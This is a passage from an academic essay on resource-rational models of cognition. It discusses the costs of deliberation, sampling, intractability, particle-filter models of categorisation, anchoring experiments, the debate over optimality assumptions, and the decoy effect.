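Raising the probability from 0.88 to 1 would add 0.12 to the agent's expected utility but 0.18 to its costs. Without the cost term, randomising could never help, because the expected utility of a mixture is an average of its options' expected utilities and so cannot exceed that of the best option.

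The result also depends heavily on the default. If the agent habitually chooses the worse option nine times out of ten, then with the same utilities and β, the best it can do is choose the better one about 45 per cent of the time. A theorist who can pick any default could therefore justify almost any bad habit, so she needs independent evidence of what the agent does without thinking.

The economists Mattsson and Weibull use three axioms to defend this way of measuring the effort of thinking. The axioms are that relabelling the options makes no difference, that ruling out more options takes more effort, and that narrowing down the options in stages takes the same total effort as doing it all at once. According to Icard, a 1969 theorem shows that only the divergence and its multiples satisfy these axioms. The third axiom is the most doubtful, since a long menu may well be easier to choose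 from when it is divided into sections.

A more serious problem is that the measure leaves out how hard the question is. For a given β, the measure assigns the same penalty to settling on one of two options whether the agent is comparing two prices or two chess moves. The theorist could use a different β for each task, but would then need some other way to measure difficulty.

Softmax behaviour is also weak evidence that people are limited in this way. If people's utilities vary in a particular way and each person always picks her favourite, the group's choices will also follow the softmax rule.

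### How many samples to take

Another way to save effort is to imagine a few possibilities instead of weighing them all. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) discusses an experiment in which people predicted the total baking time of a cake that had been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best estimate from real baking times. But individual answers varied about as much as the baking times themselves, as if each person had imagined one or two possible cakes and based their answer on those. Statisticians who use random samples in this way often take hundreds or thousands, so taking only one or two looks careless.

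Vul and colleagues asked how many samples would be worth taking if each one takes time. In their simplest case, an agent has to choose between two options, and A is the right one with probability p. Each sample independently favours A with the same probability, and the agent goes with the majority. If q is the probability that the majority favours A, the agent is right with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

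Suppose p is 0.7. With one sample, q is also 0.7, so the agent is right with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. With three samples, q is 0.7<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> × 0.3 = 0.784, and the agent's accuracy is 0.61. Five samples give 0.63. Even with unlimited samples, accuracy only approaches 0.70, because A is wrong 30 per cent of the time. (An even number of samples is no better than the odd number below it, if the agent breaks ties by flipping a coin.)

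If a correct answer scores 1 and each sample subtracts 0.02, one sample is best. The agent's expected score is then 0.560, compared with 0.554 for three samples, 0.535 for five, and 0.5 for a blind guess. If each sample subtracts 0.01, five samples are narrowly best, with an expected score of 0.585, compared with 0.584 for three and 0.570 for one.

Vul and colleagues considered the time an agent loses by sampling before it acts. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, earns $1 for each correct choice, and needs one second to act. If she guesses every time, she can make 100 choices and expect $50. If she spends a second sampling before each choice, she can make only 50 choices, so even perfect accuracy would earn her no more than $50, and she should guess. If a mistake loses as much money as a correct choice earns, one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.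 The number of samples also stays low if the agent can stop once the evidence is clear enough.

A few samples are enough because the first one provides most of the gain in accuracy. If p is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, average accuracy is 0.50 with no samples, 0.67 with one, and 0.70 with three, and it approaches 0.75 as the number of samples grows.

The argument works best for quick choices that people make many times. If a correct answer were worth 100 instead of 1 and each sample still reduced the payoff by 0.01, the best number of samples in the example above would be about 45. The argument also assumes that the agent can draw samples from the right distribution. Someone with a distorted picture of the world will make bad choices however many samples she draws.

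### Deciding how to decide

Savage suspected a paradox partly because an agent who wants to think for the best length of time has to work out what that length is, which also takes thought. It then has to decide how long to spend on that question, and so on. The same problem arises in the sampling example, because the best number of samples depends on p, which the agent does not know. It could estimate p by drawing samples, but it would then have to decide how many to draw.

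Russell and Subramanian agree that choosing the best computation for each decision is often harder than the decision itself, so they optimise the program instead. For example, the designer of a mail sorter works out the best sequence of networks once, and the machine then follows it without calculating whether to run another.

Icard replies more generally that V is a standard for assessing the agent from the outside, and the agent does not have to calculate it or even try to maximise it. If 0.02 is deducted for each sample and p is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, an agent that always draws one sample without thinking about it would do better than one that always draws three or one that always draws none. By this standard, sometimes the agent should not have deliberated at all.

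This answers the regress objection to the standard, but it offers little help to someone wondering how long to think about a problem. Icard suggests that she could use the theory to decide which habits of mind to cultivate, but he admits that this is of limited use while she is deliberating.

### Whether minds are anywhere near the optimum

Unlike a mail sorter, people have no designer, so it is an open question whether their habits are close to the best ones. Simon doubted it because he thought people's solutions to hard problems tend to be somewhat arbitrary. In a 1991 passage that Icard quotes, he wrote that bounded rationality "is not the study of optimization in relation to task environments".

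Simon's own theory can also be read as a theory of optimisation. Someone who accepts the first satisfactory offer for her house is maximising V if every sale above her acceptable price counts as equally good. Icard makes this point and quotes a joke by the economists Baumol and Quandt, who called satisficing "constrained maximization with only constraints and no maximization".

But this reply could be used to defend any behaviour, because any behaviour is optimal for some choice of U and C. The theorist could give a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. The claim that people make the best use of their resources has content only if the theorist settles the goal, the costs and the feasible programs independently of the behaviour being explained. The claim might then be true of some tasks and false of others.

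Icard's point about outside assessment does not help here either, because Simon could accept that a given mind has a best program and still deny that the mind runs it. Icard recognises this and says the descriptive project will succeed only if the theorist's version of the problem matches something in the agent's history that could have led to optimisation. The evidence has to come from experiments, such as those on anchoring and categorisation.

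### When nobody can find the optimum

The mathematics of computation gives a further reason for doubt. Computer scientists call a problem *intractable* if no method can solve every case of it in a time that grows only as a polynomial function of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For example, there are over 100,000 ways to sort 10 objects into groups and about 50 trillion ways to sort 20, so a method that checks every grouping soon becomes useless. Choosing the act with the highest expected utility is intractable in general. (Like most results of this kind, this assumes that certain famous classes of problems, such as P and NP, really are different.)

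Taking the cost of thinking into account does not make the problem easier. As Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) describe in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, defenders of resource rationality first suggest that people use shortcuts to balance accuracy and effort well. But choosing the best shortcut is another hard problem, so the defenders add a shortcut for choosing shortcuts, and finally appeal to evolution to explain why people have good ones. Rich and colleagues prove that the problem evolution would have to solve is also intractable. They show the same for the view that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, and for Gigerenzer's view that evolution supplies simple rules that are merely good enough, so giving up on the optimum does not by itself remove the difficulty.

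Some psychologists reply that people only behave *as if* they performed the rational calculation. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) examine the five most sensible interpretations of "as if" and find that none avoids the problem of intractability. This seems right, at least if people are supposed to match the rational answer in every case. Whatever process they use would have to produce that answer in the time available, and no process can do so for every case of an intractable problem.

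Two objections apply to the proposal that people only approximate the rational answer. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue that a theorist cannot rescue the claim that people compute an intractable function by adding that they use heuristics. They recommend changing the theory of what people compute. Vul and colleagues mention a second argument, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, that even adequate approximations take too much computation.

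*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) shows how little approximation can help an agent who knows how a signal came about but has to work out what it implies. Suppose the walker from the umbrella example, with her second set of utilities (8, 4 and 2), hears a forecast and knows how the forecaster produces it. If she ignores the forecast and always takes the umbrella, she is guaranteed at least half of the highest expected utility she could have had, because the worst case is carrying it on a dry day, which is worth 4 when she could have had 8. One of Liu's theorems implies that no tractable deterministic method can guarantee her more than half for every possible kind of forecast, even if there are only two possible forecasts.

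Liu also found a case in which approximation does help. An agent can get as close to the optimum as she likes by drawing random samples, provided that there are not too many possible signals and she needs to do well only on average and with high probability. This supports the idea that people think by sampling, but only for problems of that kind.

These results apply to methods that must work in every case, including very contrived ones. Real agents may face only the easy cases, and evolution needed to produce good habits only for the environments our ancestors lived in. This is a reasonable reply, but it requires the theorist to identify what makes those cases easy. Russell and Subramanian did this for the mail sorter by limiting the problem to sequences of networks with known speeds and accuracies.

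Icard's point about outside assessment works better against the objection that intractability undermines the standard itself. Russell and Subramanian note that a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, even if nobody knows which. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, go further and call bounded optimality "attainable by its very definition". This is true in that the machine could run the best program, but it does not follow that the machine, its designer or evolution could find it.

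The objection still applies to anyone who predicts that people will behave optimally without explaining how they could have come to do so. Icard admits that theorists face the same difficulty, because they cannot work out the optimal program in complex settings either. They can still use V to show that one program is better than another, but they may not know how far the better one is from the best.

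## Testing the model against behaviour and revising it

Once a theorist has worked out what a limited agent should do, she can compare it with what people do and revise the model if the two differ. These are the last two of Anderson's six steps. Researchers have gone through this cycle more than once in studying how people categorize things and estimate numbers.

### An ideal nobody could compute

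*Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) explains Anderson's analysis of categorisation with the example of someone trying to tell from an insect's appearance whether it stings. The analysis treats a category label as one more hidden property to infer from the visible ones. The ideal method is to consider every way of grouping the insects the person has met, work out how probable each grouping is, and average the groupings' predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

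Anderson's model gets the probabilities from two assumptions. The first is that a new insect is more likely to belong to a large group than to a small one. In a common version of the model, if she has met n insects, the next one belongs to a group of m insects with probability m/(n + 1) and starts a new group with probability 1/(n + 1). The second assumption is that members of a group tend to be alike. If k of a group's m members have some property, the next member has it with probability (k + 1)/(m + 2).

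Suppose the first insect was striped, the second was plain, and both stung her. Before she sees the second insect, it is equally likely to belong with the first or in a new group. If it belongs with the first, the probability that it is plain and stings is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. If it starts a new group, the probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. After it stings her, she should therefore assign a probability of 8/17, or about 0.47, to the two insects belonging together.

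The third insect is plain. The probability that it stings is 0.67 if the first two belong together and 0.61 if they do not, so an ideal agent averages these to get 0.64.

This is easy with two insects, but the number of groupings soon becomes unmanageable. Anderson's shortcut was to have the agent keep only the most probable grouping after each new object and never reconsider it. In the example, she would always decide that the first two insects belong in separate groups and predict 0.61. The shortcut is easy to compute, but its result is not guaranteed to be close to the ideal one.

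### One random particle

Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, replaced the shortcut with a *particle filter*, a method that statisticians use to update probabilities as data arrive. Here a *particle* is one grouping of all the objects the agent has seen so far. An agent with R particles proceeds as follows:

1. Start with R particles, each of which has the first object in a group of its own.
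2. When a new object arrives, list every way of adding it to each particle, whether in an existing group or a new one.
3. Work out how probable each of the resulting groupings is.
4. Draw R of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and discard the rest.
5. Average over the R particles to predict anything hidden, then return to step 2.

With enough particles, the prediction gets arbitrarily close to the ideal. With a single particle, the method differs from Anderson's shortcut only in that the agent picks a grouping at random instead of always taking the most probable one. In the insect example, such an agent predicts 0.67 in 47 per cent of cases and 0.61 in the rest. The average prediction of many such agents would be 0.64, the ideal answer, although no single agent would predict it.

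One way to compare the methods is to vary the order in which people see objects, which makes no difference to the ideal method but does seem to matter to people. In an experiment by Anderson and Michael Matessa, 40 participants saw the same 16 objects, which varied in four features. The first eight objects emphasised two of the features for half the participants and the other two for the rest. Participants then divided all 16 objects into two equal groups. Twenty-five of the 40 divided them by a feature that their first eight objects had emphasised.

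Anderson's shortcut produces this effect every time. A single random particle produces it 63 per cent of the time and 100 particles 52 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that order had no effect. People's results closely match the single particle's, but with only 40 participants the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the experiment can hardly distinguish one particle from a hundred. It is still strong evidence against the shortcut, which allows no exceptions.

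Categories with an odd member provide better evidence. J. D. Smith and John Paul Minda taught people pairs of categories in which one member of each category looked more like the members of the other, much as a whale looks like a fish. At first people put these outliers in the wrong category. Most gradually learned the right one, but some learned it much sooner than others. Sanborn and colleagues tried 80 combinations of settings for the model. With every combination, the single random particle fitted the data better than the shortcut did.

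Anderson's shortcut gets stuck because once an outlier has joined a group, that group contains a copy of it, so the same object almost always joins the same group the next time it appears. Simulated learners who used the shortcut never changed their minds about an outlier, even though the average over many of them sometimes improved as people's answers do. A learner who chooses at random will eventually put the outlier in a group of its own and then start to get it right.

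The single particle does not always fit people's behaviour best. In a classic experiment by Medin and Schaffer, the best correlation between the model and people's ratings was 0.95 for the shortcut, 0.93 for 100 particles and 0.90 for one. But the shortcut seems more sensitive to tiny differences in probability than people could plausibly be, which counts against it even where it fits well. In one set of simulations, the second-best grouping could be 99.97 per cent as probable as the best, and the shortcut's choice then depended on how precisely the computer stored its numbers.

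Random choice also explains *posterior matching*, in which people choose an answer about as often as it is likely to be true. As Fleig-Goldstein describes it, if the ideal calculation gives one grouping a probability of 0.9, about 90 per cent of people will choose it, and about 10 per cent will choose a grouping with a probability of only 0.1. We would expect this pattern if each person drew a single sample from the right distribution. People who match are right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time, when they could be right 90 per cent of the time by always choosing the likelier answer.

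None of this establishes that people keep exactly one particle. Sanborn and colleagues found that 100 particles gave about the same order effect as one if the agent drew them in proportion to the square of their probabilities. The underlying norm is also open to question. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different view of what categories are for, and its model explains several classic experiments, including Smith and Minda's, at least as well as Anderson's does.

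### The price of a second particle

If people do keep only one particle, the next question is whether they should. Icard (2014), in *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, simulated environments that fit Anderson's assumptions and gave each agent 1 point for correctly guessing a hidden feature. He included a "reflex" agent, which goes by simple counts for objects it has met before and guesses at random about new ones. The average scores were:

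| Agent | 3 objects seen, 3 features | 8 objects seen, 5 features | 30 objects seen, 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 0.561 | 0.555 | 0.654 |
| Anderson's shortcut | 0.601 | 0.626 | 0.656 |
| 1 particle | 0.573 | 0.603 | 0.625 |
| 2 particles | 0.596 | 0.623 | 0.629 |
| 5 particles | 0.606 | 0.626 | 0.642 |
| 10 particles | 0.608 | 0.640 | 0.662 |

If there is no penalty for keeping particles, an agent should keep ten, so people who keep one again depart from the optimum. The obvious revision is to add a penalty for each particle. A second particle adds 0.023, 0.020 and 0.004 points in the three environments. In a passage that Fleig-Goldstein quotes, Icard concludes that a second particle would be worth keeping only if its penalty were less than 1 to 2 per cent of the difference between the payoffs for a right and a wrong answer.

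Anderson's shortcut is more awkward to explain, because it also keeps a single grouping yet scores between 0.02 and 0.03 points more than the single random particle. Icard suggests that computation in the brain is already noisy, so picking the most probable grouping every time would take extra energy, while the random particle makes use of the noise. There is independent evidence that the brain is noisy, but nobody has shown that suppressing the noise takes energy worth as much as 2 to 3 per cent of the stakes.

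A theorist who compares only different numbers of particles could also miss the best method. After 30 objects, the reflex agent does better than an agent with five particles, and it presumably needs less computation. Icard gives a more extreme example, in which an agent estimates a quantity from a noisy reading. The ideal answer is a weighted average of the reading and the typical value, but an agent can get the same result from the formula a + bx, where x is the reading. An agent that learned a and b by trial and error did as well as the ideal after about 100,000 attempts, without any beliefs about how the readings were produced.

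Icard tentatively concludes that an agent in Anderson's environment should keep between one and five particles, given reasonable costs. But so far the costs are just set to whatever values would make people count as rational. Fleig-Goldstein acknowledges that researchers still have to build these costs into the theory and see whether it then predicts anything else.

These models ought to predict flexibility. In another simulation, Icard's agents faced random decisions in which the amount deducted from their earnings for each sample varied. Agents that always took the best fixed number of samples, two or three, earned 67.4 on average. An agent that took one sample when the deduction was large and up to 15 when it was small earned 68.5, even though it lost the equivalent of an extra sample each time for deciding how many to take. If people make good use of their resources, they should likewise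 think longer when thinking takes less effort and when mistakes have worse consequences.

### Anchoring on the first number

Experiments on anchoring test this prediction. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on. When people then estimated the true figure, those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have in mind, the *anchor*, and adjust it too little.

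An ideal agent would ignore the wheel, so being influenced by it looks like a failure of rationality. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder 2017) proposes that people stop adjusting when further thought is not worth the time. In this model, a person considers a series of small changes to her estimate and tends to accept those that make it more plausible. Each step takes time, and she takes the number of steps that minimises the expected combined loss from time spent and error.

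A simplified example shows why she should stop early. Suppose the anchor is typically 20 minutes from the truth, each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and she loses 10 points for every minute of error. The first step then saves her 40 points, the second 32, the third 25.6, and so on. If she also loses 15 points per step, she should take five steps and cover 67 per cent of the distance, but at 30 points per step she should take only two and cover 36 per cent. In both cases her estimate remains biased towards the anchor, by an amount that depends on the penalties for error and for each step.

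The evidence on whether incentives increase adjustment was mixed. People sometimes produce their own anchors, as when Americans estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest start from 212°F, the figure at sea level, and work down. They adjust more from such anchors if they are paid for accuracy, but payment usually made no difference when the experimenter had supplied the anchor. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich concluded that supplied anchors must work through some other mechanism. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson later found that incentives do increase adjustment from either kind of anchor, provided that people know which way to adjust. This fits Lieder's model, in which an extra step is worth less if it may well go in the wrong direction.

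Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, directly varied the costs of time and error. Participants learned from examples how late a bus tended to be, then predicted when a passenger would depart after seeing when he had arrived at the stop. A prediction could earn up to 100 points, worth about one cent in the first experiment. Every participant went through four conditions, losing 30 points for each second they took, 10 points for each unit of error, both, or neither.

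To measure adjustment, Lieder and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's predictions, of the form

prediction = α + β × actual delay

If someone starts from an anchor and covers a fraction β of the distance to the truth, the line relating their estimates to the true values has slope β, and the anchor is α/(1 − β), where α is the line's intercept. In the first experiment, which had 24 usable participants, people found their own anchors. On average they seemed to start from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and cover 41 per cent of the distance.

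The second experiment, with 43 usable participants, supplied an anchor. Before each prediction, participants had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time, which was three minutes after the scheduled departure of either the first bus or the second. The average adjustments, as percentages of the distance to the truth, were:

| Anchor | Cost of time | Errors free | Errors costly |
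|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | None | 43.6 | 57.8 |
| Self-generated | 30 points a second | 19.6 | 42.5 |
| Supplied | None | 30.0 | 44.4 |
| Supplied | 30 points a second | 24.5 | 32.0 |

In both experiments, people adjusted less when time was expensive and more when errors were, as predicted. But when time was expensive, making errors costly added 23 percentage points to the adjustment from people's own anchors and only 7.5 to the adjustment from supplied ones. The incentives also seemed to have less effect on people who had just considered the later time. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people may treat a supplied number as a hint that the answer is nearby, as it would be in ordinary conversation.

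A slope below 1 can arise without anchoring. The computer drew each departure time at random, so even an ideal predictor would guess too late when the bus happened to be punctual and too early when it happened to be very late. The second experiment shows that supplied numbers do influence people's predictions, which averaged 10.0 minutes with the early anchor and 12.1 with the late one. But the two scheduled buses in the sample timetable are 20 minutes apart, whereas the anchors that Lieder and colleagues estimated from the predictions were only three minutes apart. Most of what the slope measures may therefore be ordinary uncertainty. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, because participants faced the same kind of uncertainty in all of them.

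People also departed from the optimum in a way that the stated penalties cannot explain. When they lost points for time but not for errors, they could earn the most by clicking anywhere immediately, yet they still adjusted by 20 to 25 per cent. Perhaps they took some pride in being right, or found it hard to suppress a habit. Both explanations are plausible, but each adds a utility or limit to the agent that the experimenters did not specify.

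Even so, this is a better test than the one for categorisation, because the experimenters set the costs themselves instead of inferring them from the behaviour they wanted to explain. But Lieder and colleagues point out that they used only two levels of each cost, so people may simply switch between a fast way of estimating and a slow one, rather than adjusting their effort gradually as the model predicts.

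### Departures from the optimum as evidence

In both cases, researchers started with an optimal model that was wrong about people and learned from its errors. Fleig-Goldstein argues that this is the best reason for building such models. Theorists have usually defended optimality assumptions in one of three ways: as an explanation of why the mind works as it does, as a factual claim that the mind is well designed, or as a useful source of hypotheses. He adds a fourth defence, that the optimum lets researchers see discrepancies they would otherwise miss, which are evidence about the mind's hidden limits.

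His model is Newtonian astronomy, as the philosopher George Smith describes it. Newton inferred from the planets' motions that gravity very nearly obeys an inverse-square law, then treated the law as exact and universal. Astronomers calculated how the planets would move if it were, compared the results with observation, and looked for physical causes of the differences. They first found an interaction between Jupiter and Saturn that they had left out. Once they included it, they could see an unexplained irregularity in the orbit of Uranus, which led them to Neptune in 1846.

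Fleig-Goldstein says that researchers similarly find that people are close to optimal in some task, assume that people always make the best use of what they have, and look for the causes when behaviour falls short. Posterior matching and order effects suggested that people approximate the ideal with a few random samples. The gap between one particle and ten then suggested that each particle uses limited mental resources. Each step relies on earlier discoveries.

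He also argues that we learn less about how people think from their successes than from their failures. If two students give the same right answer in an exam, they may both know it, but if they give the same unusual wrong answer, one has probably copied. Similarly, very different mechanisms can all produce the best response to a problem, so matching people only where they do well is weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism. A model that also makes the same mistakes as people is more likely to have it.

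This is a good argument for calculating the optimum, but a weaker one for assuming that people reach it. Newton's law gives the exact pull between bodies of given masses at a given distance, so astronomers could work out roughly where Neptune had to be and check with a telescope. The assumption that people make the best use of their resources does not determine how much benefit would justify using another particle or another second of thought, and researchers often have no independent way to check the value they choose.

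The same method has also failed in astronomy. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune from the motion of Uranus, explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, which did not exist. Newton's law of gravity was slightly wrong, and Einstein's theory accounted for the irregularity in 1915. Fleig-Goldstein allows for this possibility, since the last reason he lists for why a model might fail is that the assumption of optimality is false. He replies that the details discovered along the way would survive, as Neptune did. This seems right for details that someone confirms independently, but a cost proposed only to save the theory would be discarded, as Vulcan was.

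### Just-so stories

Critics of Bayesian models, which treat the mind as updating probabilities as an ideal agent would, think that much of the research relies on ad hoc assumptions. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, complained that modellers neglected psychological mechanisms and seldom measured the environment people are supposed to be adapted to. Bowers and Davis (2012) called the results "just-so stories", because a modeller can choose the agent's initial credences and utilities after seeing the data. A simpler theory that doesn't assume optimality often fits equally well.

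Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a patient has a disease. If treating a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm and failing to treat a sick one does L units, she should treat when 0.1 × L is greater than 0.9, or when L is more than 9. A theorist who is free to choose L can therefore represent either decision as optimal. If the theorist may also choose the doctor's credence, they can do this even when L is known.

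Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, also questioned the choice of tasks. If researchers mostly publish tasks in which people look rational, a long list of successes shows little about the mind in general. They objected as well that models differ in how they connect probabilities to choices. In some models, people pick the most likely answer, and in others they pick each answer in proportion to its probability. It is hard to see how both could be optimal for the same kind of problem.

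Icard discusses two related criticisms. The first is that if nobody can compute the ideal answer, it is unclear why an approximation to it should count as rational. The second is that posterior matching seems to be evidence against Bayesian models, because it means that many individuals give answers to which the model assigns low probability. Sampling partly answers both criticisms, since a single sample can be the best choice when drawing more takes time. But Icard points out that this defence compares sampling only with more sampling. A complete defence would also have to show that sampling does better than quite different methods, such as his reflex agent.

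Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied to Bowers and Davis that most Bayesian modellers do not claim that people are optimal. They see probability theory as a framework for stating hypotheses about what people know and how they generalise from it. A single experiment cannot refute the framework, but particular models within it make predictions that can fail. Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) defended the robustness of the models that Marcus and Davis had criticised.

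The first reply is fair, but accepting it means giving up the claim that people make the best use of what they have, which made the models interesting as theories of rationality. The critics' point about freely chosen assumptions is stronger against some work than other work. Anderson and Schooler measured the environment separately from people's memories, and Lieder and colleagues set the penalties for time and error in advance. Icard's penalty for using a second particle has no such support yet.

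*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, a review by Rahnev and Denison (2018), describes eight classes of suboptimal decision even in perception, which should be the defenders' easiest case because seeing is ancient, constantly practised and important for survival. For example, people trade speed against accuracy badly and report more or less confidence than their accuracy warrants. Rahnev and Denison recommend that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead build detailed models of how people perceive and test them across many tasks.

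Like Fleig-Goldstein, Rahnev and Denison want to explain departures from the optimum, and they also need to know what the optimum is before they can call a decision suboptimal. But he would then look for a limit that makes the behaviour optimal after all, whereas they would accept any well-supported explanation, including that people just do the task badly.

### Models that drop the assumption

Bayesian modellers have become less attached to optimality. Fleig-Goldstein notes that many now want to use the mathematics purely to describe how people think. Tauber, Navarro and colleagues (2017) argue for this approach in *Bayesian models of cognition revisited*. They distinguish two easily confused uses of a Bayesian model, setting a standard for good reasoning and describing actual reasoning. When the model is descriptive, they estimate its parameters from people's answers.

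In the bus experiment, for example, a theorist who assumes optimality would give the agent the true distribution of delays. A theorist using Tauber and colleagues' approach would instead ask which distribution best explains each person's predictions. One participant might expect far longer delays than the examples justified. The theorist could then describe her as reasoning correctly from a mistaken belief, without claiming that her predictions were optimal.

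A model with enough adjustable parameters can describe nearly anything, so Tauber and colleagues use statistical methods that penalise unnecessary flexibility. Fleig-Goldstein objects that fitting the parameters to the data removes the discrepancies from which researchers could learn. That would be a serious loss if researchers had to choose between fitting parameters and studying discrepancies, but they can do both. They can estimate expectations from the predictions people make, then compare those expectations with the real timetable and try to explain any difference.

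A more radical alternative is to predict behaviour without a psychological theory. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large language model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did in almost every experiment.

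Such a predictor gives theorists a useful benchmark. If a rational model predicts 60 per cent of people's choices, theorists can't easily tell whether the other 40 per cent are random or follow a pattern they have missed. If Centaur predicts 75 per cent of the same choices, there must be a pattern, and theorists can look for it in the choices that only Centaur gets right.

But Centaur can predict behaviour without explaining it, because it has more than enough capacity to learn regularities that have little to do with how people think. Bowers, who had objected to just-so stories, and his colleagues reported that Centaur could recall far longer strings of digits than people can. A model that included the limits of human memory would not do that. Resource rationality tries to explain behaviour by those limits. A theory of memory limits may correctly predict fewer choices than Centaur in familiar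 experiments, yet better predict what people will do when a task demands more than they can remember.

### When a revision is ad hoc

A revision is *ad hoc* if its only merit is that it removes the mismatch that prompted it. The main sign of this is that the cost added to the model yields no new predictions. Lieder's model passes this test, at least in part. It explains the original anchoring effect by the cost of time, and it also predicts that people will adjust less when that cost rises, which they did in a new task.

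An estimate of how much effort a computation takes is also suspect if it changes whenever the data do. Suppose a theorist says that people keep one particle when they categorise insects because remembering takes a lot of effort, and ten when they follow a conversation because it takes little. She needs a reason for this difference other than that those numbers fit the data. Sanborn and colleagues mention work by Brown and Steyvers, who explained individual differences in detecting a change by giving each person a different number of particles. If this number reflects a real limit, someone who seems to have few particles in that task should also show stronger order effects in categorisation.

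A theorist should also ask what she would have said if the experiment had gone the other way. If people in the bus task had ignored the incentives, a defender of resource rationality could have replied that working out how much effort to make takes too much effort. Unless the defender could measure that effort, the theory would have survived either result, so the actual result would be much weaker evidence for it.

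Icard's account of when a second particle is worth keeping could be properly tested by varying the prize for a correct answer. At a prize of $1, a second particle is worth about 2 cents, and someone might reasonably do without it. At $100, it is worth about $2, so if keeping it still costs only a few cents, they should keep it and probably several more. The order effect that Anderson and Matessa found should then shrink from about 63 per cent towards the 52 per cent that 100 particles produce. The experiment would need roughly 300 participants at each prize to have a good chance of detecting a drop that large.

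## Deciding which parts of the model are the agent's beliefs and preferences

Even if a model passes tests like these and predicts a person's choices very well, it may still be unclear whether she is rational. Coherence and IIA are standards for beliefs and preferences, so a theorist applying them has to say which parts of the model are the person's beliefs and preferences. Aronowitz argues that this is much harder than it looks. Her main example is the decoy effect, which the diner showed when she switched to the Xi'an noodles after noticing a less tasty kind on the menu.

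### The decoy effect

In 1982 Huber, Payne and Puto asked people to choose between pairs of products, such as a cheaper beer and a better one. Two weeks later, 93 participants chose again, this time with a third option that was clearly worse than one of the original two but not the other. The share of choices going to the option that was clearly better than the third rose by nine percentage points.

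Douglas Wedell found the same effect with gambles. One of his problems offered an 83 per cent chance of $12 or a 67 per cent chance of $15, each worth about $10 on average, along with a third gamble that served as a decoy. In one version the decoy was a 78 per cent chance of $10, which has a lower chance and a smaller prize than the first gamble but a better chance than the second. In the other version it was a 62 per cent chance of $13, which has a lower chance and a smaller prize than the second gamble but a bigger prize than the first. In about 20 per cent of such matched pairs, the same person switched between versions, each time choosing the gamble that was better than the decoy in both chance and prize. Other researchers have reported decoy effects in honeybees, birds and an amoeba-like organism.

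As with the diner, fixed values cannot explain the switch, so many psychologists took the effect as proof that people do not maximise value.

### How a worse option can be informative

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, argue that it shows the opposite. Their agent wants the gamble with the highest expected value but cannot work out the values exactly. It proceeds as follows:

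1. Estimate each gamble's value from its probability and its prize, with some random error.
2. Rank the probabilities from highest to lowest, and do the same for the prizes. This is easier than estimating values, but the agent may still make mistakes.
3. Work out how much each gamble is worth on average, given the estimates, the rankings and what gambles are usually like.
4. Choose the gamble that comes out highest.

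The decoy matters because the rankings give the agent information about the options' values. In the simplest case, an agent knows only that the values of X, its rival and a decoy are independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each has an expected value of 1/2. If the agent learns that X beats the decoy, X is the larger of two such numbers, so its expected value rises to 2/3. The rival's expected value is still 1/2, so the agent should choose X.

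Gambles have two features, but the reasoning is similar. Suppose the agent knows only that gamble A has the higher probability and gamble B the larger prize, and that prizes also run from 0 to 1. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so each gamble is worth 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Now add a decoy with a smaller prize than either gamble and a probability between theirs. The largest, middle and smallest of three random numbers average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A has the highest probability and the second-largest prize, so it is worth 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. B has the lowest probability and the largest prize, so it is worth 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. A is now worth twice as much as B. If the decoy were instead worse than B in both respects and worse than A only in probability, the two values would swap.

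Wedell's participants could see the actual numbers. An agent that calculated perfectly would not need the rankings, so the model predicts no reversals when its estimates contain no error and more reversals as the error grows.

Howes and colleagues fitted the model to Wedell's results by adjusting the amount of error in the estimates, the rate of mistakes in the rankings and the weight given to probabilities. The fitted model matched his figures to within 1.2 percentage points on average. In a stricter test, they fitted these quantities only to the rate of *inverse reversals*, where a person both times picks the gamble that does not beat the decoy. The model then predicted ordinary reversals for the three decoy positions that produced them and none for a fourth, symmetrical position that did not. However, it predicted more reversals than people made.

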